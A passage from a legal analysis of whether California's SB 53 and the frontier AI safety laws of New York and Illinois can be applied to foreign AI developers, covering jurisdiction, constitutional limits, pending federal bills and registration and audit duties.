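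Other business decisions can show that a company wants customers in a particular place. In *Will Co. v. Lee* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that a Hong Kong video site had sought an American audience, partly because it had made its pages load faster in the United States and addressed its legal terms to American users. Pricing in dollars would be similar evidence against an AI developer, but only that it sought customers in the United States as a whole. For a claim under SB 53, the relevant contacts are with California, such as advertising there or accepting Californian billing addresses.

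Actual customers in California matter much more. In *McGee v. International Life Insurance Co.* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed California to hear a claim against a Texas insurer that had apparently sold just one policy in the state. That claim was about the policy, but a claim about a missing framework is less closely tied to any one sale, so the Attorney General would want to show that the developer regularly did business in California.

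A small amount of business in a state can be enough for jurisdiction. In *Keeton v. Hustler Magazine* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a libel suit in New Hampshire because the publisher regularly sold copies there, although the state accounted for less than 1 percent of the magazine's American circulation. If 400 Californians each paid the invented firm $240 a year, they would bring in $96,000, or 0.0008 percent of its revenue. That would probably be enough for jurisdiction in California if the firm knew where these customers were and kept billing them.

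If those customers use the frontier model, the missing framework concerns the risks of the same product that the firm sells in California, much as the claims against Ford concerned models that it sold in Montana. The presumption against extraterritoriality also loses much of its force, since the state would be regulating a company that does business there with that model. If they use only a small translation model, the firm sells no frontier model in California, and the arguments for jurisdiction and for applying the statute are both much weaker.

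The firm could still argue that jurisdiction is unreasonable. In *Asahi Metal Industry Co. v. Superior Court* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let California hear a dispute that by then involved only a Taiwanese tire-tube maker and its Japanese supplier. California has a far greater interest in enforcing its own safety law than it had in that dispute, and the Attorney General could not realistically sue elsewhere. The firm's best response would be to show a real conflict with its home country's law, such as a ban on publishing part of the framework. Shopify did not claim any such conflict with Canadian law.

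The effect of a research office in California depends on its work. If 30 people in Palo Alto train or test the frontier model, some of the conduct that SB 53 regulates takes place in California, and a claim about the framework relates directly to it. If they work only on speech recognition, the connection is slight. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the drug company had about 160 employees at research facilities in California, but it hadn't developed the disputed drug there. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this unrelated research didn't let the state's courts hear claims by people from elsewhere who had taken the drug outside California. After *Sullivan*, a decision by a lawyer in the Palo Alto office that the firm didn't need a framework wouldn't be enough either.

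A subsidiary formed in California is at home there, so the Attorney General could sue it in the state on any claim. That would achieve little if the foreign parent trained the model, because the subsidiary wouldn't be the developer and wouldn't have to publish the framework. Owning the subsidiary doesn't by itself subject the parent to jurisdiction in California. In *Daimler*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that an agency relationship may matter for specific jurisdiction. If the subsidiary sells the frontier model to Californians on the parent's behalf, a court could treat those sales as the parent's own. An unrelated business, such as a hotel in San Diego, wouldn't support specific jurisdiction because it has no connection to the claim.

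### Models never offered in California

Suppose the firm now has two frontier models. It sells Model A to Californians and uses Model B only internally, in its home country. SB 53 requires a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", with no exception for models kept out of California. Read literally, the law would let California regulate how the firm documents and manages Model B because the firm sells Model A there.

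A court would probably not apply all of SB 53 to a company because of one relevant link to California. In *Sullivan*, California law applied to the weeks that the instructors worked in the state but not to the weeks they worked elsewhere, although their employer had its headquarters in California. That approach suggests applying SB 53 to particular models and conduct rather than to the whole company. The act also has a severability clause, under which a court can reject one application of the act and leave the others in force.

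But a framework is harder to divide than a work record. It must describe the developer's cybersecurity, internal governance and response to incidents, which are likely to be the same for both models. And if the firm used Model B to write Model A's training data or run Model A's safety tests, it couldn't fully explain how it manages Model A's risks without discussing Model B.

The best compromise would be to require a framework that covers Model A, along with any company-wide practices and uses of Model B that affect it. The firm wouldn't have to describe tests that concern only Model B, and California couldn't fine it for handling that model badly at home. The text of SB 53 doesn't make this distinction, so the Attorney General could argue that such a limited framework is incomplete. A cautious firm could avoid that dispute by including both models, but the state could then argue that any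 later departure from the framework, even one involving only Model B, is a violation.

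## Three Supreme Court rulings on California laws that reached beyond the state

A foreign developer could argue that the U.S. Constitution bars California from applying SB 53 to it, even if a California court found that the law covers the developer and that the court has jurisdiction. That argument would probably fail for a developer that sells its frontier model to Californians and would probably succeed for one with no tie to the state.

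The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts infer from this a limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, on state laws that interfere with such commerce, even when Congress hasn't acted. State laws must also give way to federal statutes and, in some cases, to the President's foreign policy. The U.S. Supreme Court has tested three California laws with effects outside the state against these limits, upholding two and striking down one.

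### A tax based on worldwide income

California once calculated a multinational company's state tax from the income of its whole corporate group. The British bank Barclays had more than 220 companies in some 60 countries, and only three of them did business in the United States. State auditors treated the group as a single business and billed two of its companies an extra $154,098 for 1977. Colgate-Palmolive, an American group with about 75 foreign subsidiaries, received a bill of $604,765 for four years.

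Both groups lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barclay's Bank PLC v. Franchise Tax Bd* (1994), Barclays by seven votes to two. The state had used this formula:

taxable income = worldwide income × average of California's shares of the group's payroll, property and sales

Suppose a group earned $1 billion worldwide, with 1 percent of its payroll, 2 percent of its property and 6 percent of its sales in California. The average is 3 percent, so California would tax $30 million of the group's income.

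The British government objected that most of the Barclays companies had no meaningful contact with California. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the companies paying the tax undoubtedly did business there, and that California could consider the income of companies "closely intertwined" with them to estimate how much they had earned in the state.

The ordinary meaning of "revenues" in SB 53 already includes worldwide revenue, and *Barclays* removes most of the constitutional doubt about counting it. If California can use foreign income to calculate how much a company owes in tax, it can very probably use foreign revenue to decide whether a company is large.

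The ruling does much less to show that California can regulate the company in the first place. The taxpayers did business in California, while SB 53 does not require developers to do so. The tax also fell as the group's presence in the state shrank, and a group with no payroll, property or sales there would have owed nothing. SB 53 has no similar adjustment.

The tax law and SB 53 also group companies differently. Barclays and Colgate each conceded that its companies formed one integrated business, but SB 53 requires only common control, such as that linking DeepSeek and High-Flyer. Taxing companies together on that basis alone could mean taxing income with no connection to California. This objection is weaker against a size threshold, because a rich affiliate can help pay for compliance even if it is in an unrelated business.

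A foreign developer might also complain about the cost of preparing documents for an American regulator. Barclays made a similar complaint, estimating that a suitable accounting system would cost more than $5 million to set up and over $2 million a year to run. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that disproportionate burdens on outsiders can be unconstitutional but found none, because California had let Barclays use reasonable approximations. In the years just before the disputed tax year, compliance had cost the group's main British taxpayer no more than $1,250 a year. A developer would need evidence that SB 53 costs foreign companies much more than American ones.

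### Disclosing insurance policies sold in Europe

In 1999 California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose details of every policy that they or their related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, even if no one involved had ever lived in California. The Legislature wanted to help Holocaust survivors and their families claim on policies that insurers had never paid. An insurer that didn't comply would lose its state license.

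The federal government was pursuing the same claims by negotiation. Germany had agreed to set up a foundation with 10 billion marks from its government and companies, and to work with a voluntary international commission on the insurance claims. In return, the President had agreed to tell American courts that the foundation should be the only forum for such claims, and to try to persuade state governments to respect it. Similar agreements with Austria and France followed. Federal officials warned California that its law could undermine the German agreement, but the state's insurance commissioner promised to enforce the law fully.

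In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the insurers, holding that California's Holocaust disclosure law interfered with the President's conduct of foreign policy and that federal policy therefore displaced it. ThinkAdvisor's *Supreme Court Rejects Calif. Holocaust Disclosure Law* (2003) explained that the federal agreements relied on voluntary settlement and disclosure, while California threatened to revoke licenses.

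The vote was five to four. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had written the *Barclays* opinion, dissented because no agreement expressly prohibited state disclosure laws. Legal commentator Ramasastry (2003) found the dissent far more persuasive than the majority opinion and objected that the Court had struck down a state law without a direct conflict.

| | Insurance law | SB 53's framework duty |
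|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Insurers doing business in California | Large frontier developers, with no stated link to California |
| Subject | Past sales in Europe | The developer's current management of catastrophic risk |
| Related companies | Their policies must be disclosed | Their revenue counts toward the threshold |
| Penalty | Loss of the license to do business | Up to $1 million per violation |
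| Competing federal agreements | Germany, Austria and France | None apparent |

SB 53 has the weaker link to California, but the insurance law clashed far more directly with foreign policy. It applied only to policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, and was meant to help resolve claims arising from that war. SB 53 applies equally to American and foreign developers and doesn't mention any country. In *American Ins. Ass'n v. Garamendi*, a brief to the Court supporting the insurers, the Department of Justice contrasted the insurance law with one "of general applicability with only an incidental effect" abroad, a description that fits SB 53 well.

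The nearest international counterpart to SB 53 may be the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which leading AI companies promised to manage severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the commitments and the state laws share the same basic measures, including a published safety framework. A California requirement to publish a framework therefore supports the commitments. It does not conflict with any promise by the United States in them to spare foreign developers from regulation, because only companies made the commitments.

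The federal brief also argued that the insurance law regulated business outside California. The Ninth Circuit had suggested that it didn't, because the law required insurers only to provide information. The Supreme Court decided the case on foreign policy grounds and did not resolve that dispute. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning would help California defend SB 53's duty to publish a framework more than the duty to follow it, because the duty to follow it governs what engineers do.

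The insurance case also raised a due process problem that could recur under SB 53. According to the Department of Justice, the trial judge had blocked the law partly because insurers couldn't defend themselves by showing that foreign law forbade disclosure. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court didn't rule on the point. SB 53's redaction rules don't recognize foreign bans on disclosure either, so a developer whose government prohibited it from disclosing part of its framework could make the same due process argument.

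### Pork from other states

In 2018, about 63 percent of California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost falls on farmers elsewhere. Two farming groups estimated that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2 percent. They conceded that the law treated Californian and other farmers alike, but argued that the Constitution almost automatically forbids state laws that in practice control business in other states.

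In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected an almost automatic ban on state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state, though the justices disagreed about other parts of the case. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that many state laws, perhaps most, influence behavior elsewhere. For example, income taxes lead people to move, and environmental rules affect where companies build factories.

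The farmers had relied heavily on *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut had required out-of-state beer suppliers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. A supplier that wanted to cut its price in Massachusetts therefore had to consider its Connecticut price. The Court struck the law down and criticized state laws whose practical effect is to control commerce wholly outside the state.

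After *Ross*, that sentence from *Healy* no longer works as a general rule. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that *Healy* and two similar cases concerned laws that deprived outsiders of a competitive advantage, usually by tying prices in one state to prices in another. States still can't pass such laws, but SB 53 doesn't regulate prices, and it gives a San Francisco developer no advantage over one in Paris. *Healy* is therefore of little use to a foreign developer that sells its frontier model in California.

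A developer that does no business in California has a better precedent in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), which concerned an Illinois law on corporate takeovers. Four justices concluded that the law directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois, between people with no connection to the state. In a footnote to *Ross*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the Illinois law from Proposition 12, which covers only pork that companies choose to sell "within" California. SB 53 has no such limit. If California fined a developer that had trained its model abroad and sold nothing in the state, the case would resemble *MITE* much more than *Ross*.

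The Constitution's due process guarantee leads to the same result. In *Home Insurance Co. v. Dick* (1930), the Supreme Court refused to let Texas apply its law to an insurance policy issued in Mexico for a boat in Mexican waters. The man suing on the policy was a Texan living in Mexico, and nothing related to the contract had happened in Texas. This limit on applying a state's law would hold even if the developer agreed to appear in a California court, unlike the limits on personal jurisdiction.

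California could reply that a state can sometimes regulate conduct elsewhere because it causes harm in the state. The U.S. Supreme Court cited an older criminal case, *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), for the rule that a state can't prosecute an outsider for acts elsewhere that neither cause nor are intended to cause harm within its borders. The implied exception might cover a developer whose model helped someone attack Los Angeles, but failing to have a framework doesn't by itself injure anyone there.

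These cases are harder to apply to a developer that sells one model in California and keeps another for internal use abroad. *MITE* helps such a developer only partly, because the developer has a connection to the state. *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015) may be closer. California required art sellers living in the state to pay artists a royalty even on sales elsewhere, and the Ninth Circuit held that the state couldn't regulate those sales. But the court relied on the broad language in *Healy*, so it isn't clear how much of the ruling is still good law after *Ross*.

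Under *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), a neutral law can still fail if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Ross*, three justices thought judges couldn't weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral and health concerns, but the other six would have kept such balancing available. A developer selling in California would also struggle under this test. A company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations can afford to write a safety framework, and preventing a catastrophe is a substantial benefit. The cost of changing its engineers' work to comply is harder to estimate, although the developer largely chooses the commitments in its own framework.

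### Whether foreign commerce gets a stricter test

*Ross* concerned commerce among the states, so it left in place the extra protection the Supreme Court gives foreign commerce. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Court struck down a local tax on Japanese shipping containers. It held that a state tax on foreign commerce must avoid a heightened risk of multiple taxation and let the federal government "speak with one voice" in trade relations. *Barclays* later left this stricter test rather weak.

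Nearly every developed country had complained to the State Department about California's worldwide tax, and the British Parliament had passed retaliatory legislation that it could activate later. President Reagan supported a bill to limit this method of taxation. The U.S. Supreme Court still upheld the tax because Congress had studied the issue for three decades and rejected or ignored every proposal to ban it. The Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce, so objections from the executive branch weren't enough to invalidate the tax. Justice Antonin Scalia refused to apply the one-voice test at all.

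The risk of multiple taxation has no exact counterpart under SB 53. Overlapping rules do not necessarily conflict, and a developer can often use the same safety document for California and the European Union. The "one voice" requirement is more relevant, because the Chinese or French government could protest to the US government about California's enforcement. California would reply that Congress knows about state AI laws and has left them in place. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 and dropped it.

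That reply is somewhat persuasive, though less so than in *Barclays*. Congress dropped the moratorium before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and the debate was about state AI laws in general, not their effect on foreign companies. A year or two of inaction is also weaker evidence than the three decades of hearings and failed bills in *Barclays*.

### The federal position in December 2026

No federal statute displaces SB 53. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws", according to CSIS. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that SB 53 violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no federal lawsuit against SB 53 and no federal agency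 rule that overrides it.

The administration's position on safety rules changed during 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. In June the White House created a voluntary program to give the government access to new models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. SB 53 only requires a developer to state whether it uses outside evaluators, so it would be hard to argue that its framework duty is more intrusive than federal policy.

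Congress has considered several ways of treating state laws, and the main proposals became more favorable to the states over the year.

| Proposal | Date | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | June 2026 | Suspends laws on AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | July 2026 | Aims for uniform national standards instead of a patchwork |
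| Draft by Senate negotiators | September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws |
| MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act draft and revised FRONTIER Act | By December 4, 2026 | Leave stronger state laws in force |

The June proposal, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have banned state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably have suspended SB 53's framework duty, though California could have argued that the transparency report requirement survived because deployment triggers it.

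The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's requirements, which include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft would override state laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups urged senators to set a national minimum and let states go further, in a letter published by ARI (2026).

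By December all three leading bills had moved in that direction. Hashim and colleagues called their treatment of stronger state laws "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". None of the three is law, though. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that no AI bill approved by a House committee over the summer had reached a full House vote. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

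A federal law that preserved "stronger" state laws might not preserve every part of SB 53. If Congress required audited frameworks from all large developers, a company could argue that California's requirement was weaker because it lacked an audit, and that the federal rule had replaced it. The outcome would depend on the federal law's final wording. A clear territorial clause could also settle which foreign developers must publish a framework under federal law, while leaving the reach of SB 53 as uncertain as before.

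### Chinese developers and American foreign policy

American policy on Chinese AI makes a conflict like the one in *Garamendi* less likely for now. In that case, the federal government had promised to help protect German companies from further claims. CSIS describes the government's aim toward China as winning the global AI race. Requiring Alibaba or DeepSeek to explain its safety practices doesn't obstruct that aim, so federal lawyers would have little reason to ask a court to exempt a Chinese company.

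A state law can be struck down even if it shares a goal with federal law. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress had imposed its own sanctions on Burma and given the President flexibility to adjust them, and the state's harsher measures reduced that flexibility. The Department of Justice quoted the decision's statement that "a common end hardly neutralizes conflicting means".

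SB 53 is easier to defend than the Massachusetts law because it doesn't single out companies connected with a particular country. California could weaken that defense by enforcing the law selectively. If the Attorney General investigated only Chinese developers and said he was doing so to punish the Chinese government, the state would seem to be conducting its own foreign policy.

The administration might instead argue that state AI laws slow American developers and so hurt the country in its competition with China. That argument would apply to OpenAI at least as much as to DeepSeek, and it would make almost any business regulation a foreign-policy problem. The Supreme Court has also read *Garamendi* narrowly since 2003. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that a presidential memorandum couldn't make Texas courts comply with an international court's judgment. It explained that cases like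 *Garamendi* involved executive agreements to settle civil claims against foreign governments or nationals. A general executive order against state AI laws resembles those agreements even less than the memorandum did.

The risk would rise if the United States and China made an agreement on frontier AI. If each government promised to collect safety information from its own developers, exchange it confidentially and discourage further demands on the other country's companies, a California lawsuit to make DeepSeek publish a framework would interfere with that agreement, much as the insurance law interfered with federal policy. California could reasonably cite *Medellín* in response, because the agreement wouldn't settle old claims, but a court would probably take a federal objection far more seriously than it would today. An agreement with an ally could have the same effect. A French developer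 might benefit sooner than a Chinese one, since the federal government has more reason to shield a friendly country's companies from state regulators.

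## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 compared with SB 53

New York and Illinois both use SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds, so a foreign developer that counts as a large developer in California almost certainly counts as one under their laws too. But the three laws treat location differently. New York's RAISE Act covers only frontier models with a link to the state. Illinois's SB 315 requires a link for registration but mentions none for its framework and audit duties. It is therefore easier for a foreign developer to tell whether it has to publish a framework under New York's law than under the other two.

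### How New York came to California's test

The New York Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. According to Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at Wiley Rein, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment, S8828, on March 27, 2026. Hochul had complained in a memorandum that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

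Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version of New York's RAISE Act counted a developer as large if its computing costs exceeded $5 million for any one frontier model and $100 million overall. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. The term also covered any model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs.

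Under these figures, every developer of a full-scale frontier model counted as a large developer, because such a model cost more than $100 million, enough to meet both spending tests. The $5 million figure mattered only for distilled models, which can cost far less.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed the RAISE Act's spending tests and its rule on distillation. It defines a large frontier developer as SB 53 does, by revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. It doesn't specify where the developer must earn the money. The case for counting worldwide revenue is slightly stronger than in California because a separate clause ties New York's act to the state, so a foreign developer can't argue that the revenue test has to supply that link.

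The table applies both versions to four invented foreign developers, each of which offers its models in New York.

| Foreign developer | 2025 version | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Spent $400 million on a model with 2 × 10^26 operations; has $60 million in revenue and no affiliates | Large | Frontier developer, but not large |
| The same developer, controlled by a group with $2 billion in revenue | Large | Large |
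| Spent $85 million on a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations; has $5 billion in revenue | Not covered | Large |
| Spent $150 million distilling small models from another company's frontier model, including $20 million on the newest; has $5 billion in revenue | Large | Not covered |

The amendment helps developers that spend heavily but have little revenue. A developer in DeepSeek's position, with far more investment than revenue, would have been a large developer under the original version as soon as it had trained a frontier model. DeepSeek would now be one only if its revenue and High-Flyer's together exceeded $500 million. Below that level it would still have to produce transparency and incident reports, but the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers.

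Morrison Foerster describes the new definition as narrower, which is probably right at present, since training runs of 10^26 operations are expensive. Falling compute prices would have narrowed the original version as well. A run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That costs $139 million at $2 an hour and $69 million at $1. At the lower price, the original version would not have covered the model, however rich its developer was.

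Dropping distillation from the act may matter more to foreign developers, because most of their models seem to fall below 10^26 operations. A company that transfers much of a frontier model's ability into a smaller model can now stay outside it whatever the company's revenue.

New York also defines "person", which SB 53 leaves undefined. The definition lists companies, partnerships and associations, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". So a foreign ministry that trained its own model would fall outside the act, although a state-owned company probably wouldn't. The phrase "acting in concert" makes it harder for a corporate group to avoid the compute threshold by dividing the training between sister companies. Illinois uses nearly the same definition.

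### What New York's territorial clause covers

Section 1425 limits the RAISE Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. The California law has no such clause, although the New York amendment copies much of SB 53's text.

A model counts as developed partly in New York if a foreign company's engineers in Manhattan do some of the training or a data center in Buffalo runs some of it. The RAISE Act defines "deploy" the same way SB 53 does, so offering a subscription service to New Yorkers plainly counts as deploying. Offering a free download probably does too, because the definition includes copying and doesn't mention payment.

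The act doesn't define "operating", but the word ought to cover something that "deployed" doesn't. The clearest example is internal use, such as a French company's staff running an unreleased model in their New York office. The company hasn't deployed that model, because no third party has access to it. "Operating" would also cover a model that a New York laboratory runs mainly to evaluate it, since access for that purpose doesn't count as deployment.

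It is harder to say whether the word covers a copy that somebody else runs. Suppose a Chinese developer releases its weights only to customers in China, and a New York bank obtains a copy and runs it on its own computers. The model is then operating in New York, although its developer has done nothing there. Read literally, the clause would let anyone with a copy bring a foreign model under the act by running it in New York. The developer would also have trouble ending that coverage, because it can't recall the copies.

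A court might well reject that reading. "Developed" and "deployed" describe what a developer does, which suggests that "operating" also means operation by the developer. The registration section supports this view, because it applies when a large frontier developer itself chooses to "develop, deploy, or operate" a model in the state. However, the scope clause refers to models "operating" without saying who operates them, and lawmakers may have intended the difference. The office that administers the act could clarify the word by regulation, because the amendment gives it broad rulemaking power. No California agency has similar power under SB 53.

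The clause limits which models count, and so which companies must have a framework. A framework must cover the developer's frontier models, so a developer whose frontier models have no link to New York has nothing to put in one. A foreign company that develops and runs its only frontier model in its home country, and sells New Yorkers a small translation model, therefore needs no framework in New York, whatever its revenue.

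If a company sells one frontier model in New York and uses another only in its home country, the RAISE Act applies to the first but not the second. The New York framework would still have to cover any practices that the two models share. SB 53 does not state this limit, so a court would have to infer it.

The clause also affects when the duty begins. On a literal reading of SB 53, a foreign developer with enough revenue must have a framework from the start of its first frontier training run. But a model still training in Hangzhou has no link to New York yet. If the developer has no staff or servers in New York, the state's framework duty formally applies to the developer as an entity but in practice begins with a release, much like a duty triggered by deployment.

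Several law firms paraphrase the clause in ways that would change its reach. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that the act applies to developers "who make their models available in New York". That would exclude a foreign company that trains a model in the state or uses it there internally but never releases it. Davis Polk (2026) says the act covers developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Under that wording, a developer would be outside the act if only other people ran its model in the state. Neither firm defends its wording as an interpretation, and the difference won't affect most developers because they will offer their models to New Yorkers.

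Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that each of the three states' laws, "under its text", covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. This fairly summarizes New York's law for released models. But neither SB 53 nor SB 315 makes the framework duty depend on access by users in the state, so for those two laws the firm's conclusion is a prediction about how they will work, not a reading of their text.

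MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the clause could protect the act against a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. It probably would in most cases, because the clause excludes developers with no connection to New York, who would have the best constitutional argument. The protection would be weakest if the state relied on "operating" to regulate a developer whose model other people had brought into New York.

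### Registering in New York

New York requires large frontier developers to register, which California does not. The codified section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), sets out the process:

1. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York, a large developer files a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.
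2. The statement gives all the names under which the developer does business, its main address, the address of each New York office and three contacts.
3. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement names everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of the developer, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. If the parent is publicly traded, it names only owners of 50 percent or more.
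4. The developer pays a share of the cost of administering the act.
5. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

If they had to register, Mistral would list ASML as an owner, and DeepSeek would list Liang but not Tencent, whose stake is too small. Alibaba's parent is publicly traded, so it would probably have no owner to list.

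These lists of shareholdings would help officials identify a private developer's affiliates, but they don't show who can dismiss the chief executive or how investors have agreed to vote. Also, only large developers have to file, so a developer that considers itself too small because it wrongly ignored a controlling owner's revenue would not submit the form that might reveal the mistake.

The act calls for "pro rata" payments but doesn't specify whether the office should divide its costs equally, by revenue or in some other way. If the costs were $6 million a year and six developers split them equally, each would pay $1 million, equal to the maximum penalty for a first violation.

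A developer that fails to file or to correct false information can incur a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any payment it owes. If a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, arguably including the disclosure statement, the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

A local company that offers a foreign model to New Yorkers doesn't take on the developer's duties. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies that only host, license or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers. The state would have to pursue the foreign company.

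The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. That list could also be useful in California, because the two states use the same compute and revenue thresholds. A foreign developer that files in New York has in effect acknowledged that it meets both of SB 53's thresholds, though it could still argue that SB 53 doesn't apply to what it does abroad.

The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the portal requires a login and that neither the act nor the state's announcement names a company it covers. As of early December, there appears to be no public list of registrants, no report of a foreign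 developer registering and no official guidance for foreign firms.

The deadline was still weeks away, and few foreign developers, if any, seem to have crossed the compute threshold, so the lack of foreign names is not evidence that they are defying the law. More may cross it soon. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

It is also unclear how hard New York would pursue a foreign company that ignored the deadline. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say what action the state could take against companies that don't register. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported in September that the state's AI oversight office was only then getting its first full-time employee. Attorney General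 Letitia James has since announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Illinois: California's silence and an independent audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois was the third state to enact such a law for large AI developers and went further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit. The Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

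Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It includes affiliates' revenue, defines "affiliate" in the same words as California's law, and doesn't define "control". It doesn't limit revenue to money earned in Illinois or the United States either, so worldwide revenue very probably counts.

Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently. California and New York both cover a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Illinois omits those words, so a developer could argue that it isn't covered until the run passes the threshold.

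SB 315 has no general territorial clause. From January 1, 2027, a large developer must register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". The section that requires a framework and an audit contains no similar words and applies to any large frontier developer.

Illinois could draw a stronger argument from that omission than California can from its own. Courts give the most weight to a difference in wording when both provisions are in the same statute, as they are here. Illinois also seems to have copied its registration section from New York's, including a stray reference to a "large frontier model", a term neither law defines. Its legislators therefore probably worked from New York's text and left out the scope clause.

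But they may have left it out by accident, and Illinois courts presume that statutes don't apply outside the state. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's consumer fraud law didn't protect policyholders whose dealings with the insurer took place mainly elsewhere, even though State Farm had its headquarters in Illinois. The court asked whether the transactions occurred "primarily and substantially" in the state. By that standard, SB 315 probably doesn't require a framework from a developer that trained its model abroad and has never offered it in Illinois.

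The audit duty applies as widely as the framework duty, because the auditor checks compliance with the section that contains both. A foreign company that sells its frontier model to customers in Chicago would therefore probably need an auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that California and New York require no independent audit. The original RAISE Act did, but the 2026 amendment removed the requirement.

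The framework duty in Illinois starts on January 1, 2028. The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a developer first becomes large, whichever is later. A foreign developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would become large on January 1, 2028, and would have to retain an auditor starting March 31.

An audit is more intrusive than a requirement to publish a framework, because the auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents. But SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to be American or the files to leave the developer's country. A French developer could hire a qualified firm in Paris, provided that neither company had a financial interest in the other. To protect trade secrets, the developer could make the auditors read sensitive documents on its premises and restrict their notes. It would have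 to publish the report with appropriate redactions within 30 days of receiving it, and send copies to the state.

SB 315's audit requirement could be harder to meet for a Chinese developer whose government forbade it to show certain files to outsiders. The law has no exception for such a ban, and its redaction rules, like California's, recognize only American federal and state law. A developer also could not rely on an equivalent audit under European rules, because the law lets Illinois accept federal standards in place of its own but not foreign ones. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

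### One free download under three laws

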